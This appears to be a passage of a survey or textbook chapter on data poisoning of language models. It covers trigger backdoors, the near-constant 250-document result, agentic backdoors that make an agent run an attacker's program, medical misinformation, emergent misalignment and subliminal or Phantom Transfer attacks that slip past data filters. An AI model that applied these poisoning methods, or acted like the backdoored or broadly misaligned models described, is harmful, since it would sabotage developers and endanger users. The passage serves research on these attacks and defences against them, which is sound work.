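Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks, each with written instructions, so that the model learns to follow instructions for new tasks. Developers have often collected the examples from users and volunteers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used the name of a fictional spy as a trigger. They wanted the model to give a favourable judgement of any text that mentioned the spy, for instance by calling a bad review good or a threat harmless. They put poisoned examples into five of the ten training datasets, which had about 500 examples each, and tested the model on 13 other tasks.

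To choose the poisons, they treated the language model as if it were a word-counting classifier, like the spam filters in Section 2. In such a classifier, an example labelled "positive" pushes up the trigger's weight by

x · (1 − p)

where x is the number of times the trigger appears and p is the probability the classifier already gives to "positive". A text with three mentions and a p of 0.2 has a push of 2.4. A text with one mention and a p of 0.9 has a push of only 0.1. Wan and colleagues therefore searched for texts with many mentions that a language model took to be negative. When the labels had to be correct, they kept only texts that really were positive, often just barely.

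After training on 100 poisoned documents with false labels, the model classified 92.8% of negative texts about the spy as positive. When the poisoned documents were correctly labelled, the rate was 55.6% with 100 documents, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on other texts did not change.

The hundred examples made up about 2% of the training data, and the model saw each one ten times. After only two passes, the success rate with false labels was 21.4%.

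In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at every task when the trigger appeared. They kept the number of poisons at 756 and varied how many of the 756 training tasks contained them. With all the poisons in two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. With the poisons spread over 36 tasks, the loss was at least 42.9 points in every run. The effect of a given number of poisons can therefore depend heavily on how varied they are.

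### A thousandth of the pretraining data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could affect a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example conversations and applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The poisons imitated conversations in the formats of five other chatbots, because an outside attacker would not know the victim's format.

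| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the private text the model was given | Yes | In models above 1 billion weights, leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact in comparisons | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

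Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if the poisoned model differs measurably from an unpoisoned one. This is a lenient standard, and the slight bias that remained in Graf and colleagues' larger model after fine-tuning (Section 6) might also meet it.

The third attack's failure conflicts with earlier work by Hubinger and others, in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training. The attack may have failed because safety training gives the model many examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly counteract the behaviour the attack tries to teach. The poison still affected the models, since the trigger often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour.

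They tested lower rates only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens. The result therefore can't distinguish between an attack that needs a minimum share of the training data and one that needs a minimum amount of poisoned text.

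### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisons from that of their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean data while keeping the number of poisons fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. These eight combinations of model and dataset, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisons and three random seeds per number of poisons, gave 72 models in all.

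Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A backdoored model should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that a typical token had a probability of 1%. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text had visibly degraded.

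With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size tested, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100.

The poisons averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

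which is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. Since 100 documents failed there and 250 worked, the number needed for that model lies somewhere in between. The last column of the table shows what the other models would have needed if the share had been what mattered.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed if the share decided success |
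|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 100–250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 330–830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1,200–2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2,200–5,400 |

A set of 250 poisoned documents was enough to backdoor every model. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after processing similar numbers of these documents.

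More clean data might dilute the poison while a larger model learns more from each example, and these two effects could cancel out. The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion weights help rule this out, because they changed the amount of clean data without changing the model, and the attack still worked about as well. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

Clean data dilutes a backdoor so little probably because training on text that never contains the trigger does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger, as in Section 2's digit example. The result agrees with Manoj and Blum's proof for simplified classifiers.

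### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues then tried to teach a model a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computation, they started from a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, saved halfway through pretraining, and continued training it with poisoned data. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how much of each poisoned batch was poison and how often those batches appeared. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had trained on.

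Packing many poisons into one batch made them less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and all the poisons in a batch contribute to a single update. When every example in a batch was poison, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 examples, or more than 4,000 poisons, whether these came a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end. So the number of poisons needed is not always 250. But the inefficiency would hardly affect a real attacker, whose documents would be scattered through a huge corpus and rarely land in the same batch.

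In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisons mattered far more than the share. One formula that fitted the results was

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the number of training examples and k the number of poisons. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisons among 1,000 examples and about 34 among 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so these figures show only how weak the dependence on clean data is.

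The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect. When the researchers lowered it to a sixteenth of its original value, the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service needed 90 poisoned examples, up from 20, to reach 80% success.

These counts are for planting a backdoor, which later training can weaken. When Pythia continued pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how the poisons had been mixed in, though the researchers found no clear rule. In fine-tuning, poisons placed only at the start lost nearly all their effect after 100,000 clean examples.

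Training directly against the behaviour weakened the backdoor faster. After GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on at least 100 German questions with English answers, its backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. Training Pythia on 2,000 such examples almost eliminated its backdoor.

Souly and colleagues' main result concerns models straight out of pretraining and one very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, so it does not show that 250 documents could corrupt a finished assistant. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure before a model can hold a conversation, but it is also easy to learn and would be obvious to a user. Zhang and colleagues did find gibberish in finished chatbots, but they used a million tokens of poison, more than twice as much as in the 250 documents. Neither experiment shows how many documents a subtler behaviour would need.

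### Larger models and the same poison

Souly and colleagues' result would be more worrying if larger models also learned more from each poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning 24 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were harmful. One set of poisons taught the models to comply with harmful requests, another to be hostile to a politician, and a third to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next.

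Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The evidence for this trend was suggestive but inconclusive for the code backdoor, and the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. Every model was trained on the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples, so these results isolate the effect of size.

Other experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of model size. In Wan and colleagues' first experiment, a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the planted mistakes as one with 770 million. In their second, the trigger lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and lowered the score of the largest, which had 11 billion weights, by 25.0.

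Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to poisoning in 12 models of 2 to 32 billion weights. Their poisons, which had no trigger, taught a model to work a chosen animal, name, place or year into its answers whenever it did a particular task, such as writing a poem. With ten poisons among 1,000 clean examples, 11 of the 12 models did this more than 70% of the time under the settings that suited them best. Averaged over all settings, the rate was 38.8%. Mentioning the chosen item five times in each poison instead of once roughly doubled the success rate, so the content of each poison can matter as much as the number of poisons.

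The studies' different measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Bowen and colleagues emphasise how quickly models learned, while Sun and colleagues report results after six passes through the data, by which time slower models may have caught up. The kind of behaviour being taught probably matters too. A larger model may be better at applying a judgement about a person to new tasks, but that does not imply that it is easier to make it write nonsense.

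### From planted text to planted actions

An agent that runs commands can do more serious damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program on the user's computer. The attacker can change that program at any time without altering the model again.

In one experiment, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights were trained from scratch on pretraining text that was 0.1% poison. All later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on conversations and terminal commands, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning that rewarded working commands.

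One of the two triggers tested was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company.

The main measure counts a prompt as a success if the agent issues the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries. Hu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table also gives the success rate for single tries. All figures are averages over three training runs.

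| Weights | Company name, at least 1 of 32 tries | Company name, single try | Rare characters, at least 1 of 32 tries | Rare characters, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor also worked unevenly across prompts. If every prompt with the rare characters had the same 1.8% chance of triggering it on each try, 1 − 0.982³² = 44% of prompts would trigger it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so some prompts triggered it repeatedly while most never did.

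The company name may have succeeded partly because of the test prompts. It appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is normal. The rare characters appeared in requests for unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and the researchers had removed any requests to download or install something.

With both triggers, the attack succeeded more often on larger models, though individual runs varied widely. When the trigger was the company name, success rates for the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test any.

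All the models in their experiment were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so it does not test whether more clean data would dilute the poison. The largest model had the same number of poisoned documents and the same poisoning rate as the smallest. The results therefore support Bowen and colleagues' finding about model size, but provide no evidence for or against Souly and colleagues' finding about the number of poisoned documents.

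At 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues tried lower rates only with the rare characters, the 4-billion-weight model and a single training run. At least one of 32 tries succeeded for 20.0% of prompts at a rate of 0.1%, for 0.8% at 0.01%, and for 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is about 2,500 documents. The result at 0.0005% is higher than the one at 0.01%, probably by chance, but both are above the zero that the same model scored without the trigger. A few thousand documents can thus make such a backdoor work on rare occasions, but nobody has shown that they can make it work reliably.

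### Why statements worked better than demonstrations

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poison, demonstrations and statements. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command, much like the poisons of Zhang and colleagues. Statements were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as forum answers or manual pages, that presented the rule linking the trigger to the command as a fact. The table above shows results for statements. With demonstrations, the 4-billion-weight model's success rate over 32 tries was 3.2% when the trigger was the company name, compared with 92.7% for statements, and close to zero when the trigger was the rare characters.

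A demonstration shows the model exactly what to do, but Hu and colleagues suggest that it teaches a habit of replying in a certain way in conversations. Clean post-training can overwrite this habit because it also consists largely of conversations. They suggest that a statement teaches something more like a belief about what to do when the trigger appears. Clean post-training teaches the model how to issue commands as an agent but never contradicts that belief, so the model can still act on it, even in a format that none of the poisoned documents used.

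The changes during training fit this explanation. With statements and the company name, the 4-billion-weight model succeeded over 32 tries for an average of 30.2% of prompts right after pretraining, before it had learned the conversation format. The developer's clean fine-tuning then taught the model to use what it had learned from the poison, raising the average to 92.0%. The two later stages hardly changed it.

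The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the two sets of poisons also differed in other ways, including variety. The researchers generated statements in 50 writing styles but demonstrations in only 20, and Wan and colleagues' second experiment showed how much the variety of poisons can matter. Statements would be harder to filter out because they contain no conversation format that a developer could search for. But they mention the trigger and the command together, unlike the poisons in Section 8, which have no visible connection to the behaviour they cause.

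### When clean text contradicts the poison

The near-constant number of poisoned documents applies to triggers that do not appear in clean text. Poisoned text meant to spread a false belief about a common subject competes with everything else written about it, much as Nightshade's poisoned images compete with clean images of the same concept (Section 5). For this kind of attack, the poison's share of the text on that subject probably predicts success better than its share of the whole corpus or the number of poisoned documents.

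Medicine is a worrying case because many of its terms are rare. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack by adding false medical information to The Pile, a popular public training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to a summary by AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research. *Data Poisoning* (2025), an article by the market-intelligence company AMPLYFI, gives the amount as 0.001% of the training data.

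That is the same rate at which Zhang and colleagues' gibberish survived, but here it has to be compared with how often the topic appears in the training data. A supplement to the medical paper counts medical terms in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. A few false documents about a rarely mentioned drug could outnumber the true ones and still be a negligible part of the collection. The same number about blood pressure would compete with far more true documents.

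### Damage to ordinary performance

The attacks above all aim at particular behaviours. Halder and colleagues measured how much worse a language model becomes at predicting ordinary text when part of its training data is corrupt. Their measure is

D = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text) / (perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

In the experiments, the damage D was roughly proportional to p^a, where p is the poisoning rate and a is not a whole number. A smooth theory predicts an exponent of 2 (Section 4). The difference matters most at low poisoning rates. Cutting the rate to a tenth reduces the damage a hundredfold if a is 2, but only about threefold if a is ½.

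They solved a simplified model exactly to show how such exponents can arise. In it, a learner estimates many separate quantities, and each training example provides information about one of them. A few clean examples are extreme but very informative. The learner clips every value at a limit T, because otherwise a single poisoned example could do unlimited damage. Raising T keeps more of the information in the extreme examples but lets each poisoned example do more harm.

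Suppose first that each quantity has only a handful of clean examples. A poison that hits one of them then moves the estimate by an amount proportional to T, and the squared error by T². Since the proportion of quantities hit is roughly p, the total damage is about

A/T^q + B·p·T²

where A and B are constants and a larger q means that extreme examples are rarer. The first term is the cost of clipping clean data. The best choice of T makes the two terms similar in size, which gives damage proportional to p^(q/(q+2)). If q is 2, that is the square root of p.

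If every quantity has plenty of clean examples, those examples dilute each poison, and the damage is instead proportional to p^(2−2/q), which equals p when q = 2. The exponent therefore depends on how much clean data there is about each thing the model has to learn, and it doesn't have to be a whole number in either case.

The link to real language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that limited training time has an effect similar to clipping, because training stops before the model has fully learned the patterns that affect the loss only weakly. They measured the curvature of the loss in a model with 168 million weights and found the kind of distribution the hypothesis would require.

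None of these exponents can predict how often a backdoor will work, because D is an average over ordinary text, where a backdoor is meant to leave the model's behavior unchanged, while the attack success rate counts only inputs that contain the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining and the unpoisoned model 58.3%, even though the finished agent obeyed the company-name trigger in about half of single tries. Random corruption can make a model worse at everything without giving anyone control over it. Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies because a few hundred documents in a large corpus would have had too little effect on D to measure.

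## Harmless-looking text that changes a model's behaviour on other subjects

The poisoned documents in Section 7 contained the behaviour the attacker wanted, such as gibberish, a command or praise for a product. In 2025 researchers described fine-tuning data that changed how a model behaved on subjects that were not in the data. This can happen because a pretrained model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writer, including careful experts, cranks and villains. A few hundred examples on one subject may fit several of these kinds, and training can make the model write like one of them on every subject. This is the underspecification described in Section 1, except that the possible rules are much broader.

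### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues found the first clear case by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole it doesn't mention. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what to do when bored. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

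Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class had little or no effect of this kind. The assistant's code was the same in both insecure datasets, but only the dataset without these requests implied that the assistant was deceiving someone.

Fine-tuning on harmful advice can misalign a model on other subjects as well as fine-tuning on harmful code can. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions on other subjects to test models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and sampled eight answers to each question. The misalignment rates were 26.8% for medical advice, 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice.

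Some of the measured effect may come from fine-tuning in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on chemistry answers people posted on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers made the model broadly misaligned, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Further training of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one.

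Small details of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, mainly because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. After evening out the lengths, the experimenters could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Why training finds the broad rule

A model trained on bad medical answers could learn to give harmful advice only about medicine or on any subject, and the answers fit both rules equally well. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared these two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). To get a model that was harmful only about medicine, they had to penalise it whenever its answers on other subjects moved away from the original model's. For weight changes of the same overall size (norm), the broad solution fitted the training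 data better than the narrow one. Adding random noise to the weights also degraded it less. When they removed the penalty, further training turned the narrow solution into the broad one.

A toy model shows why the norm matters. Suppose a bad medical answer activates a general "harmful advice" feature with strength 3 and a "harmful medical advice" feature with strength 1, and training has to raise the answer's score by 6. Training could do this with a weight of 2 on the broad feature alone or 6 on the narrow one alone. As in Section 1's cow example, gradient descent from zero raises the weights in proportion to the features' strengths, here to 1.8 and 0.6 (3 × 1.8 + 0.6 = 6). On a question about money, only the broad feature is active, but the harmful answer's score still rises by 3 × 1.8 = 5.4.

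Pretraining could make the broad feature strong, because people who give malicious advice on one subject tend to do so on others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes supporting work in which researchers found directions in a model's activations that correspond to an "evil" persona, and narrow fine-tuning moved the model along them.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the broad solution by varying the learning rate in different patterns during training. None of the runs produced a model that behaved much better on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well. They tested only one model and one dataset, which contained risky financial advice.

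*LoRA*, the fine-tuning method used in most of these experiments, may also contribute. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. With so few weights to train, the model might be able to learn only the broad rule. But *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* found significant misalignment even at high ranks, so the small number of weights can't be the whole explanation.

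Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that some change elsewhere is unavoidable under certain conditions. If a model's output is the product θ · x and fine-tuning changes θ by Δ, then the output for another input z changes by Δ · z, which is zero only if z is at right angles to Δ. For more general models trained on a few examples with squared error, they show that, up to constants,

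average squared change on other inputs ≥ γ² × average squared change on the fine-tuning examples

where γ measures how strongly the other outputs depend on the weights that fine-tuning has to move. Keeping the weight changes small doesn't remove this effect, because fitting the examples requires some minimum movement. The bound gets weaker as the number of examples grows, and it gives only the size of the change, so it can't explain why the new answers are malicious.

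### Economics answers that shift political views

Insecure code and bad medical advice are visibly wrong. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) instead tested data that a careful reviewer would accept. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions in dry academic prose from each of three viewpoints: right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced. The answers named no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks, and the researchers judged them factually defensible.

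After fine-tuning on each set, GPT-4.1 answered questions on other subjects, and a language model scored the political lean of the answers from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning set shifted the answers 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning set 0.168 to the left. The shifts were largest on political subjects but extended to food and holiday planning. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely shifted. The balanced set also shifted the model to the right, so data that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral relative to the model.

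Datasets closer to what a company might use had similar effects. A set of 62 business and finance questions produced shifts about three-quarters as large. Fifty answers on workplace policy, which tended to explain employees' problems in terms of wider structures, moved the model 0.152 to the left.

Some of the models gave extreme answers, mostly to leading questions. One right-leaning model attributed racial gaps in test scores largely to genes, and a left-leaning one defended political violence. One model gave extreme answers to a mild prompt 28% of the time, according to Graham and colleagues' conference poster. On questions that invited hard-left views, the left-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.37, but the right-leaning model's rose almost as much, to 0.31. So fine-tuning may have weakened the models' general restraint as well as shifting their politics.

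The researchers also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This reproduced most of the shift on economics questions. On other subjects, it usually moved the answers in the same direction, but much less. The test therefore takes little compute but gives a developer only an incomplete preview of what fine-tuning would do.

The tone of training text can be enough to change a model's behaviour. One dataset contained accurate food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine. After training on it, a model's score for contradicting users who held dangerous false beliefs fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

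The political effect was much smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Part of the political effect may also come from word associations rather than political views. Models trained on right-leaning economics were more likely to choose "right" when asked which way to turn, and "starboard" over "port", but no more likely to choose east over west.

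### Traits in lists of numbers

A reader could guess the writer's outlook from the economics answers, but not from the training data in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a *teacher* model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any response that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a *student*, a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

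Their theorem explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss, such as one that falls as the model comes to prefer owls. If the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, it also lowers that loss, unless its step is exactly at right angles to the teacher's.

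A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at zero, shows how this works. Its preference for owls is 3w₁ + w₂, and its output for a list of numbers is w₁ − w₂. The teacher's step raises w₁ by 0.3 and w₂ by 0.1, which raises the owl preference by 1 and the output for the list by 0.2.

The student is trained only on that 0.2. Gradient descent raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by equal amounts, and changes of 0.1 match the teacher's number output exactly. The student's owl preference is now 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2, a fifth of the teacher's. Lowering w₂ reduced the preference, but raising w₁ increased it by more. The student's step can't oppose the teacher's, because the overlap between the two is proportional to the square of the change in the teacher's number output, which can't be negative.

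If the student has a different base model, in which the number output is w₂ − w₁, it has to lower w₁ and raise w₂ to increase that output by 0.2. This reduces its owl preference to −0.2. With unrelated starting weights, the trait is as likely to weaken as to strengthen.

The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a small network over a full training run. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student trained only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits, on images of random noise. It still classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

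The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed that component from each step, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, but it copied the three extra outputs as well as before.

### What carries the trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect in language models to a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations. They measured the average change that an instruction such as "You love cats" makes to the teacher's activations. Removing this change while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented almost all transfer, and adding it without the instruction caused the trait to transfer. The student's activations shifted in a similar direction during fine-tuning.

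This account helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and the four whose vectors had no effect when added directly to the model also failed to transfer. Transfer also depends on the optimiser. In plain stochastic gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweigh the weak signal from the trait. The more common Adam optimiser adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which lets the signal build up.

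A model's fondness for cats seems to affect the numbers it writes in large part through accidental connections, rather than real associations such as cats having nine lives. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should blur real associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. A student from a different base model wouldn't share the accidental connections.

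Unlike Blank and colleagues, Hadley and Gultepe found a steering vector in the student only if they had created the teacher's preference with a steering vector rather than an instruction. But the two teams may have been looking for different directions, because Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector computed from questions about animals, while Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the instruction itself.

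A single vector also doesn't explain everything that can transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher fine-tuned to count letters answered 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting. A student trained on the answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the best steering vector reached 48.8%. Another student, trained only on numbers, partly learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. That student received the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the finished text.

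Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general theory that also covers transfer between different models. They represent each instruction s by a vector φ(s), and each prompt p with its response r by a vector ψ(p, r), so that

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

This is the *log-linear* assumption. Let v be φ for "You love owls" minus φ for no instruction. If v · ψ is positive for a training example, the owl instruction makes the example's response more likely, and training on the example pushes the model slightly towards a preference for owls.

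Almost every example correlates slightly with v, positively or negatively. The vectors have about 10,000 dimensions, so a random unit vector typically has a component of about ±0.01 in any given direction. If someone selects 10,000 examples whose components along v average +0.01, those components add up to 100. In an unrelated direction, the positive and negative components mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1.

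Aden-Ali and colleagues used this idea to select examples from an ordinary collection of preferred and rejected answers, without writing any new text. They kept the pairs for which an instruction most increased the model's preference for the preferred answer. A student model trained on a selection of purely English text answered in Spanish. Other selections gave students a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, add that the team first removed examples directly related to the target behaviour.

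The selected data also affected models from other families, which the theory explains by assuming that different models have similar vectors ψ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed both the effect and its transfer between models. There may therefore be two kinds of signal, one that depends on a model's particular weights and one that depends on associations most language models share. Random numbers probably carry mainly the first kind, while ordinary sentences can carry both.

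Subliminal learning is also unreliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found it in only some open models, and small changes to the prompt sometimes greatly changed its strength. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

### Phantom Transfer

In February 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues introduced *Phantom Transfer*, an attack that uses ordinary instructions and answers instead of numbers. A teacher model is instructed to be brief and to feel warmly about a chosen person, country or religion. It then answers requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. Filters remove every answer that mentions the chosen subject or shows a detectable fondness for it, leaving data that looks like training in concise writing.

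Student models from several families picked up the fondness, including GPT-4.1 when it was trained on data written by Google's Gemma-3. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject when asked for its favourite in the relevant category. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Subject | 10% of data removed at random | Filtered by a model told how the attack worked | Every answer paraphrased |
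|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences applied to the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. The filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. One unrealistically strong defence used a classifier trained on labelled samples of the same poisons. It reduced the rate for Stalin to zero in GPT-4.1 Mini, but the other three rates stayed between 34% and 56%.

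The attack's strength varied unpredictably. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, but Gemma-4 did so only 6%. GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective data in favour of Stalin. Requests with many possible answers, such as requests for a story, worked far better than arithmetic, probably because the teacher can word its answers in more ways. The main tests measured stated favourites rather than harmful actions.

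Most importantly, all the training data in the main tests was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors (see Section 7), where success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

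### When clean data weakens the effect, and when it strengthens it

As with the false beliefs in Section 7, the difference depends largely on whether the clean examples contradict the poison. Phantom Transfer's main version has no trigger, so the poison pushes the model towards fondness for Reagan on every request, and clean answers to similar requests push it back. The same happens with number lists. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which subliminal transfer almost disappeared when an unbiased teacher supplied a quarter of the data.

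Clean data on other subjects contradicts the poison less directly. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal number of general ones, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still leaned left in all ten categories they checked, while the right-leaning model kept a significant shift in only two of them. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues likewise found that adding examples of good behaviour wasn't enough to prevent misalignment, and that penalising changes in the model's responses to those examples worked better.

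Clean data does little to weaken a poison if it lacks the poison's trigger (Section 7). In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that such data can even make a poison work. They instructed a teacher model to speak German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

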